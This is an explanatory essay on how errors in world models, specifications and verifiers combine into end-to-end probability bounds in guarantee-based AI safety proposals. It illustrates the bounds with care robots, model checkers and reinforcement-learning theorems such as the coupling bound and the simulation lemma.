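# How error bounds compose in guarantee-based AI safety proposals

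## The three-part guarantee and where its errors enter

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of research proposals for certifying AI systems by mathematical argument as well as by testing. A developer would supply a proof that the system stays within stated safety limits, or a proven upper bound on the probability that it exceeds them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the family and set out its common structure, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design among the field's research directions. The argument for the approach starts from the limits of testing. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release. A proof covers every case that satisfies its assumptions, including cases nobody thought to test.

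The proof, however, is about a mathematical description of the world. If that description is wrong, the list of harms is incomplete, or the proof tool has a bug, the guarantee about the real world is weaker than the one proved, by an amount that depends on how the errors combine.

### The three parts in a robot that helps people dress

Dalrymple and colleagues build the guarantee from three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The specification states formally which outcomes are acceptable, sometimes with a permitted probability of violation. The verifier establishes that the system meets the specification in the world model and produces a certificate others can check, such as a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

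Household robots are among their examples, but the parts are easier to see in a narrower machine. *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller for a robot that helps a person into a jacket. The world model is a Markov chain, which lists ten situations (dressing in progress, possible snag, undetected snag, abort and so on) and gives a probability for each move from one to another. The specification is a set of limits on that chain. For instance, the probability of ever aborting the task must stay below 10%, and dressing must finish within the allotted time in at least 95% of cases. The verifier is PRISM, a program that computes the probability of events in such chains, with an extension that returns the answer as a formula in the transition probabilities. As it works, the robot re-estimates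 those probabilities from its sensors and from what the person tells it, and puts them into the formula. If a limit is no longer met, the robot slows down or stops.

The formal definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has the same shape. A specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a pair (π, m), where π is the system's policy, its rule for choosing actions, and m is the world model. The verifier computes or bounds ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range. This definition includes m but not the real world. A separate requirement on the people who build m connects the two: m should cover all future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate them. A sound over-approximation allows everything the real system can do, and usually more. Where nobody knows the right probabilities, m may return a whole set of distributions.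 The verifier therefore proves something about m, and the match between m and the care home is an assumption until someone supports it with evidence.

"Sound" has a related meaning for verifiers. A sound verifier never certifies a false statement about the model, though it may fail to certify a true one. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on an eleven-step scale:

| Level | What the verifier delivers |
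| --- | --- |
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Tests: ad hoc, then standardised, then randomly generated from templates |
| 4–5 | Automated search for inputs that cause failure, first from outside the system, then using its internal states |
| 6–7 | Probabilistic methods that would cover every input if they ran forever |
| 8 | The same, with a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite run |
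| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | Level 9 with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They count only Levels 8, 9 and 10 as strong guarantees, but their general definition also admits asymptotic guarantees like those at Levels 6 and 7. Asymptotic guarantees establish eventual convergence but give no figure for any particular day, so they can't be used to calculate total risk. Level 8 does give a figure, but it measures coverage, so someone still has to estimate how often the robot will meet the uncovered part. An exact formula for the dressing robot's chain would be at Level 9 if the tool is sound, but the transition probabilities used in the formula are running estimates with no such guarantee.

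### A failure at each stage

If a model's transition probabilities are wrong, a correct calculation can still give a wrong result. *Towards Adaptive Planning of Assistive-care Robot Tasks* (Hamilton, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2022) simulated a robot that patrols a home to check on a frail resident. The computed probability of success for one route was 97%, but it fell to 40% when the resident's predicted path was added to the map. A certificate based on the first map would have contained no mathematical error. The 40% also depends on a modelling choice, because the designers set how much a person's presence raises the risk of a corridor. The drop therefore shows how sensitive the result is to the model's assumptions, and neither figure is a measured success rate. The robot was able to replan and found a route with a success probability of about 96%.

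The dressing robot shows what a specification can leave out. Rafiq and colleagues model only garment snags, and say that full assurance would need a wider range of scenarios. A separate low-level controller responds to reports of pain, but none of the model's ten states represents a wrenched shoulder or a fall, so no proof about the chain can bound the probability of either. The published code contains a less obvious gap between a requirement and its formula. The written requirement is that dressing succeeds in at least 90% of executions, but the formula requires a 90% probability of *eventually* reaching the completed state. In the code, the robot returns home after an abort and then starts again. As long as each attempt has some chance of working, the robot eventually completes the task with probability 1, however many attempts fail first. Verifying the formula therefore would not show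 that the robot meets the written requirement.

The verifier can also introduce errors. Value iteration, the standard algorithm in tools like PRISM, repeatedly updates its estimate of a probability and stops when two successive estimates nearly agree. This does not limit how far the estimate is from the true answer, and Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, note that the result can be arbitrarily wrong for some inputs. Sound replacements exist, but rounding can still make their results wrong. Hartmanns (2021), in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*, tested whether several tools could tell that a probability of ½ + 10⁻¹⁸ was not at most ½. PRISM wrongly reported that it was in its default configuration, and Storm, another widely used tool, did so even with its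 "sound" option switched on. An excess of 10⁻¹⁸ is harmless in itself, but Hartmanns points out that in some models tiny differences change the overall answer a great deal. Rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up at every operation prevents these errors. Kohlen and colleagues wrote an implementation that does this, with a machine-checked proof of correctness and competitive speed.

Proof assistants can also accept invalid proofs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known conjecture about number sequences. It was accepted by Lean, a language for proofs in which a program called the kernel checks every step. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the error to a missing check in the kernel. A week-old version of an independent checker also accepted the file, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers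 had a fix ready an hour after the report. By October, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Lean came with four additional kernels, one of them with a proof of its own consistency. That proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel but does not cover the compiler and runtime beneath it. *log who watches the watchers* documents a memory bug in Lean's runtime that a crafted 156-byte ZIP file could trigger.

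### Putting the errors into one unit

These errors have no common unit, so each has to be converted into a probability before they can be added. A transition probability may be off by 0.05, and a sensor may misplace the person's hand by two centimetres. An estimate from trial data comes with a confidence parameter δ, the probability that the bound is false because the sample was unlucky. The possibility that the list of harms is incomplete has no unit.

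In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) carry out two of these conversions for a car that brakes when its camera detects an obstacle. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and count how often the camera detects it in each. From each count, they compute an interval for the detection probability. To keep the chance that any interval misses the true probability to at most δ, they divide δ equally among the bins. With 50 bins and δ = 1%, each interval may miss with probability 0.02%. This relies on the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities.

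Distance needs a further step because detection gets worse as the obstacle gets farther away, even within a single bin. Cleaveland and colleagues fit a curve to all the data, measure how much it changes across the bin, and widen the interval by that amount on both sides. In their synthetic test, the detection probability falls with distance, is ½ at 35 metres, and changes by about 0.12 across a five-metre bin centred there. The method thus converts uncertainty about position into uncertainty about probability, which the model checker can use. It assumes that the fitted curve changes at least as much within each bin as the real detection probability does. This largely held in the case studies but still lacks a theoretical justification.

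Doubts without a unit call for judgement. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) treats a claim such as "the system has no faults" as absolute and expresses confidence in it as a subjective probability. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, show what such a number can do. Let c be the probability that the software has no faults, and q the probability that it fails on one demand if it does have faults. The probability that it survives n independent demands is then

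c + (1 − c)(1 − q)ⁿ.

Only the second term shrinks as n grows, so with c = 0.99, survival stays above 99% for a thousand demands or a billion. A doubt that is settled once, such as whether the verifier has a bug that affects this certificate, therefore doesn't accumulate like an error that can occur anew at every step. However, the final figure mixes frequencies with degrees of belief, so it can be no more reliable than those beliefs.

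### The simplest end-to-end bound

An end-to-end bound is an upper limit on the probability of harm in the real world, after the errors of every stage are counted. It applies to a stated horizon, meaning the number of steps, or the length of time, that the guarantee covers. Let p be the certified probability that the robot violates its specification within the horizon. Suppose first that all three parts are good: the real robot and resident behave as the model allows, every harm that matters violates the specification, and the certificate is true of the model. Then the probability of harm is at most p. Harm can happen in any other way only if at least one part has failed, and the union bound limits the probability of that. So

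P(harm) ≤ p + P(model fails) + P(specification fails) + P(verifier fails).

The sum is a valid bound whether or not the failures are independent, though knowing how the stages depend on one another may allow a tighter one.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) derives a more general version for catastrophic risks. If X is the catastrophe and A means "the safety argument is sound", then P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A). The four-term sum is the cautious version, which treats harm as certain whenever a part fails. In the paper's example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. If the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument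 is unknown, the upper bound is about one in a thousand, and tightening the proof to reduce p from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² barely changes it.

Ord and colleagues split A into an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation. The first two correspond to the world model here and the third to the verifier. They have no term for the specification. They hardly need one for their test case, the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, but a guarantee for a care robot does need one.

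The one-in-a-thousand chance is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Biomedical papers are a loose comparison for machine-checked certificates, whose calculations are far more reliable, but a closer one for the hand-built models and specifications that the certificates rest on.

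### Errors that recur at every step

The four-term sum treats the model as either right or wrong, but real models are slightly wrong all the time. Dalrymple and colleagues address this in a footnote. They write that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step over the first n steps, and a proof shows that the policy meets an n-step specification in that model, then we should believe that the policy meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

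The product depends on a condition that the footnote leaves implicit: at each step, the probability of an error must be at most ε *given that no error has occurred so far*. Multiplying the conditional probabilities of success then gives an overall success probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Independence between steps is sufficient but not necessary. If ε is only the overall error rate at each step, the success probability can be lower than the product. For example, if a sleeve has a hidden tear at one of 1,000 equally likely positions and a robot passes each position once, the model is wrong at any given step with probability 0.001. The product would give a 37% chance of an error-free run, but the actual chance is 0 because the robot is certain to reach the tear. If instead one jacket in a thousand is of a kind the model gets wrong at every step, the error rate per step is the same, but 99.9%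 of runs are error-free. The rate alone supports only the union bound, which gives a success probability of at least 1 − nε.

For a probabilistic model, a common way to define "wrong at this step" is to measure ε in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the model's predicted distribution and the true one are within ε of each other, a simulated step and a real one can be paired so that they disagree with probability at most ε. When that holds in every state the robot can reach, whatever happened before, the conditional requirement holds too. A low average error on test data is not enough, because a robot that plans with its model does not visit states at random. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that optimisation can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically.

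With ε = 0.001 the two formulas give these lower limits on the probability that the property holds in the real world:

| Steps (n) | Product, (1 − ε)ⁿ | Union bound, 1 − nε |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 90% |
| 500 | 60.6% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | below zero |

Keeping the probability at 99% over a million steps requires an ε of about 10⁻⁸ by either formula. A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes a million steps in a little over a day. The same arithmetic applies to software. *AI for software engineering* (2025) cites Dijkstra's 1970 remark that if each of N modules is independently correct with probability p, the whole system is correct with probability pᴺ. At p = 0.999, a system of 5,000 modules has less than a 1% chance of being entirely correct.

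A vacuous bound is a true bound that rules nothing out, such as a failure probability of at most 1. The union bound in the table becomes vacuous at 1,000 steps. The product bound never quite does, but a guaranteed success probability of 0.005% is no use to a care home. A bound stops being useful earlier, once the failure probability it allows exceeds the application's limit. If the robot may fail in at most 10% of runs, ε = 0.001 uses up that allowance after 105 steps, even when the certified failure probability inside the model is zero.

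Graceful degradation means that the end-to-end bound worsens roughly in proportion to the errors of the stages and stays useful at the required horizon. The same formula can meet or fail this definition depending on nε, the number of steps times the model error. At ε = 10⁻⁸ and a million steps, nε is 0.01, and doubling the model error moves the failure bound from about 1% to about 2%. At ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, nε is 1 and the bound is no longer useful. Whether a proposal degrades gracefully therefore depends partly on the mathematics, since some systems correct their errors before they add up, and partly on how small an ε anyone can achieve and demonstrate.

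Dalrymple and colleagues suggest shortening n. An operator could deploy the system for a limited period, monitor it for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and switch to a trustworthy backup if any appear. Shorter periods do not help by themselves, since ten periods of 100 steps at ε = 0.001 leave the same 37% as one period of 1,000. They help when a monitor catches an error before it does harm, or when fresh data makes the next model more accurate.

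### What theorems, experiments and field records can show

A theorem can show how a bound grows with n and ε for every system that meets its assumptions, and a worst-case example like the torn sleeve can show that no better bound follows from those assumptions. Neither can give the value of ε for a particular resident and jacket.

Experiments can test whether a computed bound holds in a setting where the true value is known, and how loose the bound is. In the synthetic braking test, the range that Cleaveland and colleagues computed contained the observed safety probability at every bin width they tried. Without the widening for distance, it did so only for very small bins. Experiments can also measure how performance declines as a model's assumptions fail. Hamilton and colleagues ran 25,000 simulated missions at each of eleven levels of unpredictability in the resident's movements, and the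 success rate fell from 99.8% to about 88.5%. The decline was gentle, but it was measured in one simulated home and shows only how often the robot succeeded. A guarantee computed for the same robot could still have become vacuous.

Field records are the only one of the three kinds of evidence that includes errors nobody modelled, because they count harms regardless of which stage let them through. For the same reason, a good record is weak evidence about the quality of any one certificate. Field records also support only limited claims about future operation. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) defends a method that can return zero as the guaranteed probability that software will handle its future demands, even after it has handled most past ones correctly. A bound of zero is vacuous, but it is the right answer when the evidence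 cannot exclude the worst case. Rushby and colleagues note that an aircraft type makes about 1,000 test flights before certification, against perhaps 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights over its life. They explain that certifiers can manage with so few because approval initially needs to cover only something like the first six months and a small fleet. If those flights are free of failures, they support confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet.

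## Theorems on wrong probabilities in the world model

The product (1 − ε)ⁿ, which Dalrymple and colleagues give in a footnote, is a special case of a theorem about Markov chains. The theorem applies to any event that depends on a fixed number of steps, and simple examples show that no better bound follows from the number of steps and the model error alone. Better bounds are possible with more information about the system, such as how long its task lasts or where an error can lead.

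### Markov chains and Markov decision processes

In a Markov chain, such as the dressing robot's ten-state model, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. In a Markov decision process, the system also picks an action in each state, and the state and action together determine the probabilities for the next state. Once a designer fixes the policy, the decision process becomes a Markov chain.

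The standard methods for both assume exact transition probabilities. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that nobody has exact probabilities when they come from data. A theorem about model error therefore has to compare two chains, the one the verifier analysed and the one that describes what really happens.

### The coupling bound

Suppose in a certain state the model gives a 95% chance that dressing continues, 4% that the garment snags and 1% that the robot aborts, while the true figures are 93%, 5% and 2%. The overlap between the two distributions is the sum of the smaller figure for each outcome, 93% + 4% + 1% = 98%. The remaining 2% is their total variation distance, ε.

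We can run a simulated robot and a real one from the same state with linked randomness, which mathematicians call a coupling. With probability 98%, both get the same outcome from the common part. Otherwise each gets an outcome from its own remainder, so the simulated robot continues while the real one snags or aborts. This coupling leaves each robot's own probabilities unchanged and makes the two agree as often as possible.

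As long as the robots have agreed so far, they are in the same state, so the argument applies again and they part at the next step with probability at most ε. They are still together after k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ. If they are, any event E that depends only on those k steps has happened to both or to neither. Its two probabilities can therefore differ by no more than the probability that the robots have parted:

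|P(E in the real world) − P(E in the model)| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ ≤ kε.

In the proof, the true distribution may depend on the whole history, provided it always stays within ε of the model's, so the real world need not be a Markov chain.

That result requires the two processes to share the same states, but a home has far more states than any model of it. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) proves the bound for chains with different states. The proof uses approximate probabilistic bisimulation, a relation that pairs states with the same labels. Labels are the facts a specification can mention, such as "snagged". If one state in a pair moves into a set of states with probability p, the other must move into the matching set with probability at least p − ε.

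A value of ε means little without the exact wording of this condition. Some other researchers use a weaker definition, which compares the two probabilities only for sets that contain every partner of each of their members. If neighbouring states in a row behave almost identically but the first and last behave in opposite ways, this definition treats the whole row as one set, so a jump from one end to the other counts as no error. Bian and Abate show that under this definition, for any ε above zero, two "matching" states can differ completely after two steps, with one certain to reach the target and the other unable to.

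No smaller bound holds in general. If one chain never fails and a copy of it fails with probability ε at each step, their failure probabilities after k steps differ by exactly 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For a particular pair of chains, the gap can be much smaller. The paper's case study models rain and humidity at a resort. Replacing continuous humidity with 1,000 levels gave ε = 0.001. The simplified model gave a probability of 0.3654 for two consecutive rainy days within the next three, with a guaranteed margin of 0.003. The exact answer was 0.3658, so the actual error was about a seventh of the margin.

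Under this bound, the true probability of failure can be far higher than the one a safety certificate gives. Suppose a verifier proves that a robot fails with probability at most 10⁻⁷ at each step, which comes to 0.01% over 1,000 steps. If ε is 10⁻⁴, the true probability of failure at each step can be as high as 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁴. Over 1,000 steps that is 9.5%, about 950 times the certified figure.

| Certified failure per step | Model error ε | Certified failure over 1,000 steps | Possible failure in the real world |
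| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁴ | 0.0000001% | 9.5% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.01% | 0.02% |

The third column gives the bound the verifier proves inside the model. The fourth gives the resulting bound for the world, which is guaranteed only if ε holds in every state the robot can reach. Making the proven bound 100,000 times smaller leaves the fourth column unchanged to one decimal place, while making ε ten times smaller cuts it almost tenfold.

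### Long horizons

Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, point out that the bound "rapidly converges to 1" as the number of steps grows, which makes it unsuitable for long horizons. With no limit on the number of steps, the bound is useless, and a better proof would not help. They describe three states, each within ε of the other two, from which the probability of ever reaching a goal is 0, ½ and 1. Such a gap can arise when the system never leaves one state but leaves another for the goal with probability ε at each step. These two states are within ε of each other, yet the system never reaches the goal from the first and is certain to reach it eventually from the second.

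Many tasks end, however, which allows a better bound. Let N be the number of steps until harm has either happened or become impossible. The probabilities of harm in the model and in the real world then differ by at most ε times the expected value of N. Spork and colleagues credit this theorem to Haesaert and others, and contribute an example that meets the bound exactly. If a dressing attempt takes 200 steps on average and ε is 10⁻⁴, the difference is at most 2 percentage points, however long the slowest attempt lasts. The theorem holds whether the average is taken in the model or in the real world, so a verifier can compute it in the model.

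The theorem applies only if the model and the real world agree about which states rule out any further harm. If the model treats harm as impossible once the jacket is finished, but the resident can still trip over a trailing sleeve, the theorem does not apply. It also does not help with a robot that is on duty indefinitely, because harm then always remains possible and N can be enormous.

Predicting several steps at once also reduces the number of opportunities for error. *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes models that take a sequence of h actions and predict the next h states without feeding their own predictions back in. The coupling then has k/h chances to fail instead of k. But behaviour over h steps is harder to learn, so each prediction may be less accurate. The method improves the bound only if the error of an h-step prediction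 is below roughly hε.

In cryptography, error that grows in proportion to the number of steps does no harm, because ε is so small. *Sound Approximate and Asymptotic Probabilistic Bisimulations for PCTL* (Bartoletti, Murgia and Zunino, 2023) compares an ideal padlock, which nobody can open without the combination, with a real one that an attacker may open by guessing. The paper proves that the error grows at most linearly with the number of steps, even for specifications that nest one probability limit inside another. With a 128-bit key, a single guess succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. After 2⁶⁴ guesses, or about 18 billion billion, the probability of a break-in is still only 2⁻⁶⁴. But cryptographers can shrink ε by choosing a longer key, and a modeller has no comparable way to make a model match a resident more closely.

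When a specification sets its horizon in hours, the number of steps is uncertain. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2025) extends the coupling bound to chains that move at random times. It uses separate tolerances for where the system goes next and how soon it moves. Combining them can hide a serious error. In the paper's example, raising one transition rate from 10 to 11 per unit of time barely affects the chance of reaching the goal by a deadline, but an equally large change elsewhere in the chain cuts the probability of moving to the goal from 1/2 to 1/21. If only the destinations are uncertain and moves occur at a rate of q per hour, averaging the coupling bound over the random number of moves gives a bound of 1 − e^(−εqt) after t hours. This bound reaches the allowed error sooner for a system that acts more often.

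### The simulation lemma

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, has its own theorem about wrong models. Researchers there usually replace the fixed horizon with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. A policy's value is its expected total discounted reward. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the value is at most 1/(1 − γ). This bound also serves as an effective horizon, so γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 steps.

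The simulation lemma limits the difference between a policy's value in the model and in the real world. Luo and colleagues credit it to Kearns and Singh (2002). If the total variation error is at most ε for every state and action, and the model has the rewards right, the difference is at most

γε/(1 − γ)².

The usual proof bounds the error one step at a time. Let Δ be the largest error in value at any state. The model misplaces at most ε of the probability, which contributes an error of at most ε/(1 − γ), since no value exceeds 1/(1 − γ). The rest of the probability is placed correctly and contributes at most Δ. Both errors arise one step later, so they are discounted by γ. Hence Δ ≤ γε/(1 − γ) + γΔ, and solving for Δ gives the lemma.

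The bound is quadratic in the effective horizon. With ε = 0.001, it is 9.9 for a horizon of 100 steps and 999 for a horizon of 1,000. Part of this hundredfold increase occurs because the longer horizon has ten times as much reward to lose. As a share of the maximum value, the bound grows in proportion to the horizon, from 9.9% to 99.9%.

The proof also overcounts. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, observe that it charges for a fresh ε at every step, including on probability that the model has already misplaced, so the total can exceed 1. They track how much the two distributions overlap. At each step at least a fraction 1 − ε of the overlap survives, as in the coupling argument, and adding up the discounted steps gives a bound that nobody can improve. (They measure model error by a distance twice as large as total variation, so their formula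 contains ε/2.) Let x = γε/(1 − γ), which is roughly the model error times the effective horizon. As a share of the maximum value, the original lemma gives x and the tight bound gives x/(1 + x). For ε = 0.001:

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | Original lemma, x | Tight bound, x/(1 + x) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.90% | 0.89% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 99.9% | 50.0% |
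| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 1,000% | 90.9% |

The original lemma can allow an error larger than the maximum value because its proof is loose. This looseness accounts for very little of the loss at horizons where a guarantee might still be useful. If an application can tolerate an error of 10% of the maximum value, the original lemma requires x to be at most 0.1, while the tight bound allows 0.111, so the better proof permits a model error 11% larger. At a tolerance of 1%, it permits one about 1% larger. Lobel and Parr also show that for small errors the original lemma is the best possible linear approximation. The 90.9% in the last row actually occurs in a two-state example where the model predicts a reward of 1 forever and the real system falls into a worthless state with probability ε at each step.

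Discounting gives little weight to distant harms, a drawback for safety that a better proof can't remove. With γ = 0.99, a harm at step 1,000 counts for about 0.004% of what it would count now. Bartoletti and colleagues avoid discounted measures because they can give almost the same value to a secure system and one that an attacker can break after a moderate number of steps. A discounted guarantee suits a task that might end at each step with probability 1 − γ. If the robot will certainly still be working at step 1,000, the coupling bound for 1,000 steps is more appropriate.

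### Error at every state and error on average

The coupling bound and the simulation lemma both need a limit on ε that holds at every state. Luo and colleagues note that such a limit is hard to achieve or even assess, because people usually train a model to be accurate on average over the data they have. A natural response is to prove bounds from the average error instead.

*Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) does this for policies learned by a neural network. Its method compresses a continuous environment into a small Markov decision process that tools such as PRISM can check. Let L be the model's average total variation error over the states and actions that the policy visits in the long run. Then the model's prediction of the discounted probability of reaching a chosen set of states is wrong by at most γL/(1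 − γ), also on average over those visits. This bound has the same form as x in the simulation lemma, with L in place of ε. An operator can estimate a quantity slightly larger than L by running the policy.

A small average error can hide a complete failure in one state. L can be 10⁻⁴ because the model is slightly wrong everywhere, or because it is entirely wrong in one state that the policy visits once in 10,000 steps and perfect in all others. Delgrange and colleagues give a bound for individual states, which limits how much two real states can differ when the model merges them into one. It multiplies the average bound by the sum of the reciprocals of the two states' visiting frequencies. With γ = 0.99 and L = 10⁻⁴, the average bound is about 1%. If the policy visits each of the two states once in 10,000 steps, the multiplier is 20,000 and the limit on the difference between two probabilities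 becomes 198, which is uninformative because probabilities can't differ by more than 1. A decent policy rarely visits dangerous states, so the bound is weakest for the states that matter most to a safety argument.

These results also assume that the process is ergodic, meaning roughly that it keeps returning to all its states and settles into stable long-run frequencies. Delgrange and colleagues argue that most reinforcement learning meets this assumption because training restarts after each episode. But a care home can't restart after a resident breaks a hip, so for irreversible harms like this, the long-run average describes the training set-up better than the care home.

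### Planning with a wrong model

Averages have a further weakness when a planner chooses actions by their predicted results. Suppose a delivery robot has 1,000 routes to choose from. For 999 of them, the model correctly predicts a 2% chance of collision. For the last, it predicts 0% when the true chance is 50%. The average error over all routes is only 0.05 percentage points, but a planner that minimises predicted collisions picks the last route, where the error is 50 percentage points.

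Even when the planner works correctly, an error that makes a route look safer than it is moves the route up the ranking, and an error in the other direction moves it down. Optimistic errors are therefore more common among the top-ranked routes than among all the candidates, and a longer list of candidates gives the planner more chances to choose a route with a large one. A mistake in the specification can lead a planner to favor a route in the same way.

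*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes how this could happen in a warehouse. A robot trains mostly in the main corridor and then identifies a rarely used shortcut as the better route. Because the training data contain none of the forklifts that use the shortcut, the model predicts that it is safe. The example is hypothetical, but the mechanism needs only a planner and a model whose errors are uneven.

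A limit on ε that holds everywhere applies to every policy, including the one the planner picks, so that policy's real value falls short of its predicted value by no more than the simulation lemma's bound. Lobel and Parr add that the policy with the highest predicted value is worse than the truly best policy by at most twice that bound. In the delivery example, the model error on the last route is 0.5, so a limit covering every route would have had to be at least 0.5, too large for anyone to have trusted the prediction.

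An average model error holds only for the policy under which it was measured. To account for this, Luo and colleagues give a second version of the simulation lemma, which takes the average error under the policy that collected the data and adds a penalty that grows as the new policy departs from the old one. With γ = 0.99 and a perfect model, the penalty stays below 10% of the maximum value only if the new policy differs from the old in at most about one decision in 4,000. This leaves a planner almost no room to improve on what people or earlier policies already did.

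An operator could instead choose the policy first and then measure the model's average error while running it. The resulting bound on the average error is valid for that policy until the next round of planning. But the operator has to run the new policy in the real world before the guarantee exists, and those runs may be dangerous.

Delgrange points to a more cautious approach, safe policy improvement. It considers every world model consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if that policy improves on the old one in all of them. In the warehouse, some of those models would include forklifts in the shortcut, so the planner would stay in the corridor. Existing versions need a lot of data and mostly work for small, finite sets of states.

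### Sets of probabilities

Keeping many models open at once also works inside the verifier. A robust Markov decision process gives, for each state and action, a set of distributions in place of one. In the simplest kind, an interval Markov decision process, each transition has a lower and an upper limit. The verifier then computes the highest probability of harm that any member of the set allows. Let h₀(s) be 1 for harmful states and 0 for all others. For k + 1 remaining steps and a state s that is not already harmful,

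hₖ₊₁(s) = minₐ max_P Σ P(s′) hₖ(s′),

where the maximum runs over the permitted distributions P for action a, the sum runs over next states s′, and the minimum picks the safest action. In harmful states h stays at 1. Suilen and colleagues describe this as a game between the system and an opponent, by custom named "nature", that picks the worst permitted distribution.

For intervals, the inner maximum is quick to compute. Suppose that from some state dressing finishes with probability between 0.90 and 0.98, the garment snags with probability between 0.01 and 0.08, and the robot injures the person with probability between 0.005 and 0.03, and that a snag leads to injury 20% of the time. The verifier starts from the lower limits, which add up to 0.915, and distributes the remaining 0.085 to the worst outcomes first. It raises injury to its limit of 0.03, then adds the remaining 0.06 to snags,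 which reach 0.07. Finishing stays at 0.90. The worst-case probability of injury is therefore 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.07 = 4.4%. Distributing the 0.085 in the opposite order gives the best case, 0.8%.

If the true distribution lies in the model's set of distributions at every step, the real probability of harm cannot exceed the computed maximum. The bound proved in the model then also holds in the world, with no separate allowance for wrong probabilities. The model is a sound over-approximation, so uncertainty about the probabilities loosens the bound without making it false. PRISM and Storm both support models of this kind.

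Sets of probabilities can also handle what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can justify any single probability. A modeller who knows only that p lies between 0.4 and 0.6 might enter 0.5, and the certificate would be false if p were 0.6. Entering the whole interval avoids the guess, but the answer is then also a range. For a warehouse shortcut with no data, the only justifiable interval for the probability of a collision is 0 to 1. The worst case is then certain collision, so a planner that minimises the worst case will not prefer the shortcut. If the robot has no other route, the certificate is vacuous, because it says only that the probability of a collision is at most 1.

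Sets do not always give a tighter bound than coupling. For the chain that fails with an unknown probability between 0 and ε at each step, the worst-case probability of failure over k steps is again 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. Sets give a tighter bound when the structure of the system limits the harm that errors in the probabilities can cause. Suppose that these errors can only cause extra snags, and that 1% of snags lead to harm. With ε = 10⁻⁴ and 1,000 steps, the coupling bound allows an extra 9.5% probability of harm, because it treats every disagreement as harmful. A verifier that computes the worst case over the set finds an extra probability of about 0.1%.

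That improvement depends on the strong assumption that no error leads directly to harm. Suilen and colleagues note that standard methods often require every member of the set to have the same possible transitions. If the model gives a transition zero probability, so does every alternative in the set. The set then protects against wrong probabilities but not against missing transitions. For example, widening the intervals in Rafiq and colleagues' dressing chain would never introduce a fall, because the chain has no state for one.

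### Fixed and changing probabilities

A set can also be much looser than the modeller's knowledge. Suppose a robot asks a resident whether to continue, and the resident says yes with an unknown probability p between 0.4 and 0.6, independently each time. If p is the same for both answers, the probability of a yes followed by a no is p(1 − p), which lies between 0.24 and 0.25. If p may change between answers, the probability is highest when p is 0.6 for the first and 0.4 for the second, which gives 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The lowest possible value is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Allowing p to change widens the interval for this probability from 0.01 to 0.20.

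The ratio between the two bounds grows when the pattern repeats. For the same interval, the probability of ten such pairs in a row is at most 0.25¹⁰ (about one in a million) if p is fixed, and at most 0.36¹⁰ (about one in 27,000) if p can change. The second bound is about 38 times larger.

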